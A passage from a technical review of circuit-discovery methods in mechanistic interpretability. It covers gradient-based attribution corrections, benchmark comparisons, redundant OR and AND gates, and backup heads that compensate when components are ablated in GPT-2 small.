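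Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many such cases in Pythia models, a family of open language models, of up to 12 billion parameters. They studied attribution patching for nodes, which uses the same formula as EAP with the gradient taken at the node's output. Queries and keys were often far more important than their estimates implied. Their correction, the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after:

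estimate = (A_patched − A_clean) · ∂M/∂A

where A is the head's attention pattern. In the example, the fix would use the true drop of 0.88. For all queries and keys together it costs less than two extra forward passes.

Averaging along a line, as EAP-IG does, leaves some of the problem in place. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed the gradient for one edge of the indirect-object circuit and found it close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. With only five steps, a good share of the average comes from stretches where the gradient carries almost no information. EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. It starts at the clean activation and repeatedly moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the corrupted output:

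γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖,  where gⱼ is the gradient of ‖G(γⱼ) − G(z′)‖²

The method then averages the gradient of the metric over these points. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three sizes of GPT-2 and six datasets, and report gains in faithfulness over earlier gradient methods of up to 17.7% on a single dataset. The update moves toward the corrupted run's output rather than its activation, so the path may pass through points that differ in other ways from anything between the two prompts.

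### Effects that cancel

An accurate gradient estimate can still give an important component a score of zero. Suppose that a head in layer 5 of a 12-layer model has a direct effect of +3 on the logit difference, and an indirect effect of −3 through a layer 9 head that reads its output. These effects cancel, so the gradient estimate and actual patching both correctly give the layer 5 head a total effect of 0 on this prompt. But its connections to the output and to the layer 9 head each change the logit difference by 3, and a circuit without them leaves out real computation.

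Scoring edges only partly solves the problem of cancelling effects. The edge from the layer-5 head to the output scores +3 and the edge to the layer-9 head scores −3, so both look important. But the effect of any edge into the layer-5 head runs through both routes and cancels. A search that keeps only high-scoring edges will therefore remove the head's incoming edges. If it then prunes nodes with no incoming edges, it will remove the head too.

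Kramár and colleagues were concerned with a similar case, in which the direct and indirect effects almost cancel, so a modest error in one can reduce the estimated total to zero. If the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.7, the true total is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a ninth, the estimate becomes 3 − 3 = 0.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and combines the absolute values of the estimates. With L layers, the score is

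(1/(L − 1)) Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|,  ℓ = 1, …, L

For the layer-5 head, blocking layer 9 removes the indirect effect and leaves the direct effect of 3. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and so does blocking any of the other ten, because the two effects still cancel. The score is 3/11, or about 0.27. A head with only a direct effect of 3 would score 3, so GradDrop ranks the cancelled head above the many components that do nothing, but still lower than it should.

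AtP* is attribution patching with both GradDrop and the QK fix. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter, then run real patching on the highest-scoring nodes and discard those whose effect is small. This step would find the head with a total effect of 0.3 but discard the head with a total of exactly 0, because real patching measures the total too.

Most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the QK fix. GradDrop helped most clearly with three MLP neurons whose importance the plain method had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, and averaging over many prompts reduces it, so Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method mainly for single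 prompt pairs. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that number if some intermediate results are reused.

The method also checks for nodes the filter missed by patching random subsets of the remaining nodes. The results put an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. This check assumes that effects are roughly additive, so it is least reliable where components interact strongly.

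### Redistribution inside the softmax

Attention weights must add up to one, so removing attention from one position moves it to others. If the others hold the same information, the output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If either of the first two attention scores is removed, its weight moves to the other and the output is still 1. If both are removed, all the weight moves to the third position and the output is 0.

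The gradient has the same blind spot. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, the gradient with respect to the underlying attention score aⱼ is

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term in the sum compares position j with another position k. The term is zero when the two are equally useful, because gⱼ − gₖ is zero, and close to zero when k gets almost no attention, because sₖ is close to zero. A position that carries the same information as all the others the head attends to therefore gets a gradient near zero, however much the head depends on them jointly. Averaging over blended prompts may not help, because the redundancy may persist in every blend.

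Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), keeps EAP's formula but changes the backward pass in three places. It computes the softmax gradient as if the attention scores were half as large. This flattens the attention pattern, so positions with different information get more weight and the comparison is no longer zero. For example, if the three scores are 6, 6 and 0, the third position has a weight of about 0.001. Halving the scores raises that weight to 0.024, and the gradient for the other two grows accordingly.

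Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so removing one component makes the rest of the stream larger. GIM also prevents this by holding the rescaling factor constant. Another change corrects the gradient estimate when two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. Suppose a query is 4 times the input X and a key is 5 times X. At X = 3 their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting X to zero removes all of it. The usual gradient estimate of this effect is 360, because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key. GIM halves the gradient wherever two such quantities are multiplied, which gives 180 here.

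Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. Yet the softmax correction, which accounts for self-repair, seems to matter less than GIM's other two corrections. The researchers removed the corrections one at a time and tested GIM on the related task of identifying the input tokens that matter most to a prediction. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, one of the scores for this task fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax correction. It fell to 0.37 when the rescaling was no longer held constant, and to 0.09 without the correction for products. The pattern was similar on most of the other datasets for that model.

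Edin and colleagues call the softmax correction naive because it assumes that any change affects all the interacting positions together. The ordinary gradient would be more accurate for a change that reaches only one of them. Halving products is also crude, since a component may affect the query but hardly affect the key.

### Scoring whole paths

When an algorithm corrupts an edge, the receiving node's output changes, and the change spreads to everything downstream. The score therefore covers all the paths that continue from that edge. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score one complete path at a time. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, starts with the difference δ between the corrupted and clean messages at the beginning of the path. At each later node f, with clean input x_f, it computes

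new δ = f(x_f + δ) − f(x_f)

and passes only this difference to the next node on the path. At the end it adds the last δ to the final residual stream and measures the change in the output. Everything off the path keeps its clean value, so each test runs only the nodes on the path instead of the whole model.

This separates the direct effect of +3 from the indirect effect of −3, because they belong to different paths. But a model has too many paths to test them all, so IPE searches backwards from the output. It scores a partial path from some node to the output, extends it if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise drops it and all its extensions. This assumes that no complete path matters more than the partial path it extends. The assumption fails when two contributions cancel at a node before the output. If a head receives one signal worth +3 and another worth −3, the partial path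 from that head scores 0, so IPE drops it without testing the paths that carry the two signals.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the much larger number of possible edges. The number of paths the search has to examine also grows exponentially as the threshold falls, which they concede makes the current version unsuitable for much larger models. The difficulty already shows in Qwen2.5, a model with half a billion parameters and more layers than GPT-2 small, where IPE did barely better than chance. They suspect that the search found too few edges.

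### How researchers compare the methods

Early comparisons measured how well an algorithm recovered a circuit that people had traced by hand. Conmy and colleagues varied each method's threshold and plotted the share of published edges it found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. By this measure, on three of five tasks, including the indirect-object task, ACDC beat both subnetwork probing and a method that ranks heads by importance. The test can be no better than the published circuits, and the circuit for the indirect-object task has known gaps.

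A large overlap also doesn't mean that two circuits work alike. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a word's category with the circuit for naming a capital's country. The two share 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit achieved 61% faithfulness on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit only 20% on the category task. A few edges, such as the one from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, matter much more than the rest, but an overlap score counts all edges equally.

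The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, uses faithfulness instead. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

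f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

The benchmark summarises the nine values with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, build different circuits for the two measures. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest positive scores, which tends to leave out components that work against the right answer. For CMD they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, so these components stay in.

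Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged three kinds of gradient score with a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores and improved how edges are selected. They found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign across ten samples of the indirect-object task, seeming to help on one sample and hurt on another, so their method resamples the prompts and drops edges with an unstable sign. The third team entered IPE.

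The table gives CPR first and CMD second. It combines figures from Arad and colleagues, Brunello and colleagues and Edin and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5, indirect object | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Real patching of each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
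| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Gradient scores averaged with a mask | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with better selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| IPE | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| GIM (CPR only) | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure. They did not compare running times, and most submissions covered only some of the models and tasks. GIM has the highest CPR in most settings, averaging 2.13 over all tasks and models compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but its CMD is about as good as EAP-IG's. Edin and colleagues used the public test questions while the competition used private ones, though the two papers give the same CPR values for real patching, EAP and EAP-IG.

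In Qwen2.5, real patching does much worse than EAP-IG, which is meant to approximate it. On the indirect-object task, real patching has a CMD of 0.49, while EAP-IG has 0.02. This agrees with what Hanna and colleagues found on some tasks in GPT-2 small, and it suggests that scoring edges separately causes more of the weakness than the approximation does.

A CPR of 2.43 means that the isolated circuits, averaged over all sizes, prefer the right name almost two and a half times as strongly as the model does. This is partly because they leave out components like the negative name movers, which are part of how the model works, so a CPR above 1 is not a sign of a good explanation. CMD penalises circuits for exaggerating the model's preference, but it hardly separates the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where every method in the table with a CMD, except random scores, gets 0.02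 or 0.03.

CMD also barely reflects how well small circuits perform. The area is measured over circuit size, so circuits below 1% of the graph contribute only about a hundredth of the total. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 2% and matched the model perfectly above that would have a CMD of about 0.02. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits of 1–2% of the edges, because larger ones are harder to interpret.

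Neither score tests completeness, so a circuit with only one of two redundant routes can get a perfect CMD. The benchmark also uses the same kind of corrupted prompt for the search and the test, so the test misses anything the search missed because of that choice. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation, because it may reach the same output in a different way.

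## OR gates and other joint effects that single interventions miss

When two connections do the same job, a search that changes one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Conmy and colleagues showed this with a toy transformer in an appendix to their paper on ACDC. The toy has one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream that holds a single number. On the only prompt in the test, each head adds 1 to the stream, and the MLP layer then computes

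1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if at least one head outputs 1, and 0 if neither does. The MLP layer is therefore an OR gate, and the correct circuit consists of the two edges that lead into it from the heads.

Conmy and colleagues ran three search methods, replacing activations with zeros. ACDC found one of the two edges. Removing the first head's output left the result at 1, so ACDC deleted that edge. Removing the second head's output then changed the result to 0, so ACDC kept the other edge. Subnetwork probing also found only one head, along with several nodes that do nothing, and Conmy and colleagues were unsure why. A method that ranks heads by a gradient-based importance score found neither head. They say the toy model has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which would help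 with real language models.

### The arithmetic of three gates

Let a and b be two inputs that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The OR gate is min(1, a + b), the toy's formula in another form. An AND gate, which needs both inputs, is max(0, a + b − 1). The third case is the plain sum a + b.

| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one input lowers the output by | 0 | 1 | 1 |
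| Denoising one input raises the output by | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Changing both inputs changes the output by | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient for each input, clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each input, corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average gradient, both inputs moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Noising one input of the OR gate has no effect, because the other input keeps the output at 1, but denoising one input restores the whole output. With the AND gate, noising one input breaks the output and denoising one input has no effect, as with the neuron in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example. With the sum, noising or denoising one input changes the output.

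EAP takes its gradient on the clean run, where the OR gate is flat, so it gives both inputs a score of zero. Averaging gradients can help, but only if both inputs move together. If a and b rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, while their sum is below 1, and 0 for the second half, so each input gets a credit of 0.5. If a moves alone while b stays at its clean value, the sum never falls below 1, so the gradient stays at zero and a gets no credit, and the same is true of b when it moves alone.

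EAP-IG, as Hanna and colleagues published it, blends the embeddings of the two prompts and recomputes everything that follows, so it moves both inputs. With their five steps, each input of the OR gate would score 0.4 and each input of the AND gate 0.6, assuming the heads' outputs change evenly from one blend to the next. If both heads had already switched on at the first blend, all five gradients would be zero and EAP-IG would miss the OR gate too. IPE scores whole paths without averaging gradients. It sends a change along one path and keeps everything else clean, so it moves only one input at a time and scores both OR inputs at zero.

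### Searching in both directions

Noising exposes AND gates and denoising exposes OR gates, so a search that does both might find everything. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, first worked out what the three main families of search recover in each direction, and checked the answers on toy transformers modelled on Conmy and colleagues'. Both directions find all the inputs to a sum. For the other two gates the results were:

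| Method | OR, noising | AND, noising | OR, denoising | AND, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | one input | all | all | one input |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | none | all | all | none |
| Learned mask (Edge Pruning) | one input | all | all | one input |

ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep only one of an OR gate's two inputs, and which one they keep is more or less accidental. It depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning. The mask has to keep one input to reproduce the model's output, but the size penalty removes the other. EAP finds neither input, because it estimates each edge's effect with all the other edges intact.

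Chen and colleagues use these gates to explain why a small faithful circuit tends to be incomplete. Suppose a model adds the outputs of a two-input AND gate and a two-input OR gate. The smallest faithful circuit needs both AND inputs but only one OR input. For completeness, they use a weaker test, in which they remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether performance drops. The smallest circuit that passes this test has both OR inputs but only one AND input, because removing one input is enough to disable the AND gate. Only a circuit with all four inputs is both faithful and complete by this test.

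The combined method changes each family of search differently. ACDC adds the change in KL divergence in the clean run to the change in the corrupted run and compares the total with its threshold. EAP adds the gradient estimates from the two runs. Edge Pruning trains one mask for each direction and averages them, because gradients from the two objectives can interfere if both are used to train a single mask.

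For EAP, adding the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs is close to what EAP-IG already does. EAP-IG averages gradients along the line between the two runs, and adding the gradients at the two ends gives a crude version of that average, multiplied by two. The gates therefore get scores of 1, 1 and 2 instead of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Chen and colleagues compared their version with plain EAP but not with EAP-IG, so it is unclear whether the combination would improve on EAP-IG.

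They tested GPT-2 small on three tasks: the indirect-object task, completing a year with a later one, and a grammatical task in which the model completes "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". Circuits had 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 edges. After removing each circuit, they measured KL divergence and accuracy. Removing a combined circuit did noticeably more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected from the table of gates.

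The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task at 5,000 edges, two noising circuits disagreed on about 510 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did. The difference was 127 for ACDC and 14.5 for EAP. The researchers attribute the extra variation to the arbitrary choice among OR inputs. This fits the small difference for EAP, which finds no OR inputs. For Edge Pruning, the lower variation could also come from averaging two trained masks to make the combined mask, which would reduce random variation even in a network without OR gates.

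Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, while circuits from denoising alone were less faithful. With EAP, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful than those from noising, presumably because a circuit without any input to an OR gate loses the gate's contribution entirely. Chen and colleagues concede that, without a general gain in faithfulness, they can't easily show directly that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe the contribution as largely theoretical. They suggest one practical use. If one task needs an edge and another requires its removal, knowing that the edge is one of several OR inputs for the first task would resolve the conflict.

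### Are the gates really there?

Chen and colleagues also use the comparison between the two circuits to label edges. They class an edge as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as part of a sum if both do. To check these labels on the indirect-object task, they removed one or two edges entering the same node, with 30 repetitions per node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two edges in a sum did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this partly follows from the labelling, since noising selects edges whose removal matters and OR edges are the ones it misses.

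The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many edges that belong to sums appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. If the noising circuit is much smaller, these edges look like OR edges instead. Chen and colleagues kept the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. They found that a score for such errors was acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so they assumed equal sizes throughout.

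Assuming that the two sets are the same size forces the number of AND edges to equal the number of OR edges, whatever the network does, because each set then has the same number of members outside their overlap. Chen and colleagues report that ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and sum edges, and they attribute this to ACDC not ranking edges by effect. But the equal set sizes are enough to explain at least the match between AND and OR. A network with many AND gates and few OR gates would be hard to recognise with this method.

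In the indirect-object circuit, the edges into an AND gate usually come from heads with different roles. For example, name movers appear to need both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. The edges into an OR gate come almost entirely from heads with the same role, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. The labelling procedure doesn't use the roles, so this agreement between labels and roles is some evidence that the OR edges are interchangeable. Sums contributed the most to the output and tended to combine early and late layers.

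Not every joint effect fits the three gates. Testing one edge at a time, by noising or denoising, misses the majority vote that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described, although Chen and colleagues hold that any circuit is a combination of the gates. With five identical voters, noising one leaves four clean votes, so the behaviour continues. Denoising one gives a single clean vote, so the behaviour stays off. All gradients are zero both when every vote is clean and when every vote is corrupted. The vote could be written as an OR over every group of three voters, but the network has no separate nodes for those groups, so a search over its actual edges cannot find them.

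A greedy search does better but is still incomplete. In the noising direction, it deletes the first two voters and keeps the other three, because deleting a third would change the outcome. In the denoising direction, restoring the first two changes nothing, so the search discards them. If both searches use the same order, combining their results still misses two of the five voters.

### Measuring an interaction

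The gates are extreme cases of something that can vary by degree. Let E(a) be the drop in the output from noising component a, and E(a, b) the drop from noising a and b together. Their interaction is the joint effect minus the separate effects:

I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

For the OR gate this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, for the AND gate 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and for the sum 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A positive value means that each component compensates for the loss of the other, so the separate effects understate the joint effect. A negative value means that the separate effects count the same loss twice. The two edges into f₁ in the two-block network have a negative interaction, 4 − 4 − 2 = −2.

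Single-component patching already contains traces of these interactions. Write f(a, b) for the output, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Denoising a measures f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), and noising a measures f(1, 1) − f(0, 1). The first minus the second is

f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) − f(1, 1)

which is exactly I(a, b). So when only two components are involved, patching one of them in both directions gives their interaction without any test of the pair. A disagreement between noising and denoising is a measurement of how far the component's effect depends on its surroundings.

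In a real network, the surroundings are all the other components. The difference then combines a's interactions with all of them, so it can show that a interacts with something but not with what. It can also be zero despite interactions, as in the majority vote, where neither noising nor denoising a single voter has any effect.

Testing pairs directly would identify the partners. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing all 10,296 pairs of heads is feasible, but its 11,611 edges form about 67 million pairs. Even testing every pair may not be enough, because an OR gate with three inputs still works when any two are removed. Every pair has an effect of zero and an interaction of zero, and only removing all three inputs reveals the gate.

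### Pre-emption and broken chains

Philosophers have long known that removing one cause at a time can give the wrong answer about what caused an event. The simplest account of causation holds that C caused E if E would not have happened without C, and ablation relies on the same reasoning. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes two standard objections to this account and applies them to neural networks.

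Single interventions can miss redundant causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the rocks act as an OR gate because either one is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither rock counts as a cause if a cause must be something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that respond to geographical and political terms and both excite a third neuron that predicts country names. The two neurons do different things, but they may be interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, and a search that intervenes on one neuron at a time on those prompts could miss both.

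In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's has nothing left to break. The corresponding case in a network is a main component that suppresses a backup, which takes over only if the main component fails. Mueller cites the backup heads of the indirect-object circuit as an example. He says ordinary ablation would discover the main component but not the backup. This holds if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. If it compensates fully, ablating the main component also leaves the output unchanged, and only measuring that component's direct effect would reveal its role.

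Denoising exposes OR gates but not necessarily backups. If the main component keeps the backup inactive on clean prompts, the backup's stored clean output is close to zero, and copying it into a corrupted run restores nothing. Mueller recommends ablating active components and also injecting high activations into inactive ones. The injections could reveal an inactive backup.

His other objection is that a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final result. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. It doesn't follow that the hiker survived because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. In a network, component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A also triggers another effect that cancels B's contribution, as with the layer-5 head whose two effects cancelled.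 A search that requires every node to affect the output will drop A.

The effect is sure to reach the output if every route from A to the output passes through B and A can put B into any state. Mueller argues that these conditions rarely hold for single neurons or heads, because many components influence B and many routes bypass it. The whole residual stream at a given layer would be a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as a unit.

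Mueller illustrates what such a search can miss with Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Marks and colleagues had traced a circuit for this behaviour in terms of features, learned units that are each supposed to stand for one recognisable property. One feature promotes the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't show how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this feature's activation instead of on the logit difference. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the second and for increasing sequences in the third, all leading to the original feature. A separate chain responded to commas and then to commas in lists of numbers.

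The new search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than the behaviour. It includes such features because it keeps everything that affects some intermediate node, and this soon makes the graph too large to understand. Mueller suggests keeping some of these local causes and using more varied prompts to filter out the ones that matter only for a particular dataset.

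It is less certain how often redundancy makes a search fail in practice. Mueller points out that researchers had documented pre-emption in language models, but not groups of simultaneously active components where any one would be enough to produce the effect. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component still makes a measurable difference. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues published a year later come closest to a counterexample, but their labels depend on thresholds and on the assumption of equal sizes. A weak edge may be labeled redundant because removing it has only a small effect.

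Mueller argues that even if a search misses only a few components, the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, circuits will systematically leave those kinds out. Effects in a network are continuous, but this does not help much, because the researcher eventually applies a cut-off and each component is either in the circuit or not.

### Suppressing neurons in groups

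A circuit drawn as a graph cannot record that two neurons together affect a third, because each edge joins only two nodes. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses a directed simplicial complex, which adds triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts to a graph's edges. An edge from a to t records that suppressing a changes t, and a triangle on a, b and t records that suppressing a and b together changes t. A four-dimensional structure records the effect of suppressing four neurons together on a fifth.

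Bleher gradually changes the input so that the chosen neurons' activations fall at equal rates, and lets the network compute everything else as usual. He does this instead of setting the activations to zero, which could put the network into a state that no input would produce. He then uses a statistical test over 128 inputs to determine whether the target neuron has changed by more than a small margin. He also records how much suppression it takes before the effect appears.

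The construction starts with single neurons and builds up to larger groups. It tests a triangle only if the complex already contains all three of its edges, and a larger structure only if the complex already contains all the smaller structures within it. This reduces the number of tests. With N neurons, testing the effect of every group on every non-overlapping group would take on the order of 3^N tests.

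The experiments used networks that sort points in a plane by quadrant, with seven or eight neurons in total across two hidden layers. In the hand-built networks, whose computation Bleher knew exactly, the complexes had at most 23 elements, counting the neurons, and nothing of higher dimension than a triangle. In the trained networks, the complexes had up to 365 elements, and four of the eight reached dimension four. These larger complexes might suggest that training had produced elaborate joint computation.

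However, networks with random weights gave structures of similar size. Bleher built 24 complexes from untrained networks, using the same inputs as for the trained ones, and three of these complexes also reached dimension four. In one of the two designs, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant. For one quadrant, the three untrained networks gave 8, 370 and 419 elements, compared with 220 after training. In the other design, all twelve were smaller than their trained counterparts, but the largest came close, with 327 elements against 346. As Bleher says, size and dimension therefore don't show that a network has learned anything.

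A more basic problem with reading the triangles as interactions is that the test checks only whether suppressing two neurons together has an effect, without comparing that effect to the effect of suppressing each one alone. Two inputs to a plain sum could therefore pass the test, even though their interaction is zero.

The method can also miss real interactions. In one hand-built network, a neuron for the upper right quadrant combines a neuron that detects positive x with one that detects positive y, much like an AND gate. Suppressing the x detector moves the input sideways and leaves the y detector unchanged, so there is no edge between the two detectors. Without that edge, the method never tests the triangle formed by the three neurons, and the AND gate appears as two ordinary edges. With an OR gate, if suppressing either input alone left the target unchanged, the method would also miss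 the edges to the target and would never suppress both inputs together.

The complexes largely agree with established methods on connections that an ordinary circuit can represent. Bleher compared them with ACDC, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG in 32 cases. In 26 of these, the other method kept every edge in the complex that follows an actual connection between the two hidden layers. But such edges made up only a third to a half of all edges in the complexes. Many of the rest run backwards, from a later neuron to an earlier one, because changing the input to suppress the later neuron also changes the earlier one. These backward edges describe which activations change together and don't show that a signal travels along the edge.

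Bleher's idea of suppressing neurons jointly would still be useful with a test that compares joint and separate effects, which he lists as necessary further work. The number of possible tests is also an obstacle, since it grows roughly as N^(k+1) for groups of up to k neurons. Bleher says this restricts the method to small networks unless researchers limit the search to neurons they already suspect.

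### The cost of testing every group

Better software may not remove this obstacle. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how the difficulty of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. They prove results for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units, under different definitions of what a circuit should do.

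Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm always solves them in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The NP-hard problems include finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input, finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and finding a small set whose patched activations produce a chosen output. As far as anyone knows, the first problem is even harder when the circuit must work on all possible inputs. The problems remain hard for shallow networks and under the standard kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues examined.

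ACDC is still fast enough to use because it solves an easier problem. It runs in polynomial time, so in general it is unlikely to find minimal circuits, in which every part is necessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which reproduce the behaviour and contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but in which any number of the other neurons may be unnecessary. They prove that an algorithm can always find one in polynomial time. They suggest that this explains why discovered circuits often contain unnecessary parts and why results vary so much between tasks and settings.

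These results describe the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. Some of the hard problems can also be translated efficiently into the problem of satisfying a logical formula, which existing programs often solve well in practice. This works for finding a sufficient circuit for given inputs, but not for finding one for all inputs.

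The result most relevant to redundancy concerns the more modest question of whether the output stays the same when a researcher removes any k or fewer neurons from a set H of suspected neurons. This is also hard to check in general, but the difficulty depends on the size of H, not the size of the network. Even in a large network, a researcher can test all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 neurons, but must first choose the right 20. An OR gate gives little indication of where to look. Mueller thinks pre-emption may be easier to find, because a researcher can remove the components already in the circuit and see which others begin to affect the output.

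## Backup heads that act only after other heads are removed

In the indirect-object circuit, the three name movers contribute almost all of the preference for "Mary" over "John". But when Gong and colleagues set the outputs of all three heads to zero, the logit difference on one sentence template fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads made up for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it is a problem for any method that judges a component by the effect of removing it.

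Each head's direct contribution to the logit difference shows where the compensation came from. The row above the total is what remains after subtracting the heads' contributions.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 |

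The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16, so the backups account for only about half of the repair. The other heads include the two negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of "Mary". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that one of them, head 10.7, lowers a token's logit when the token has appeared in the text and earlier components already predict it. Without the name movers, the head has much less to suppress. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to that mechanism.

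Self-repair therefore covers at least two processes that produce much the same output. A backup head can start contributing more to the task, or a suppressing head can stop counteracting what other heads contribute.

Backup head 10.6 already gives "Mary" 29% of its attention from the final word in the intact model, but it adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the removal. They are in the same layer as the first two name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so their outputs are the same whether or not the name movers are there. Their contributions can change only through the final rescaling of the residual stream.

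To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by another 0.57. Removing only the name movers lowered it by 0.28 and removing only the backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing both lowered it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the separate effects. With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference still favored the right name by about 1.27.

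### The Hydra effect

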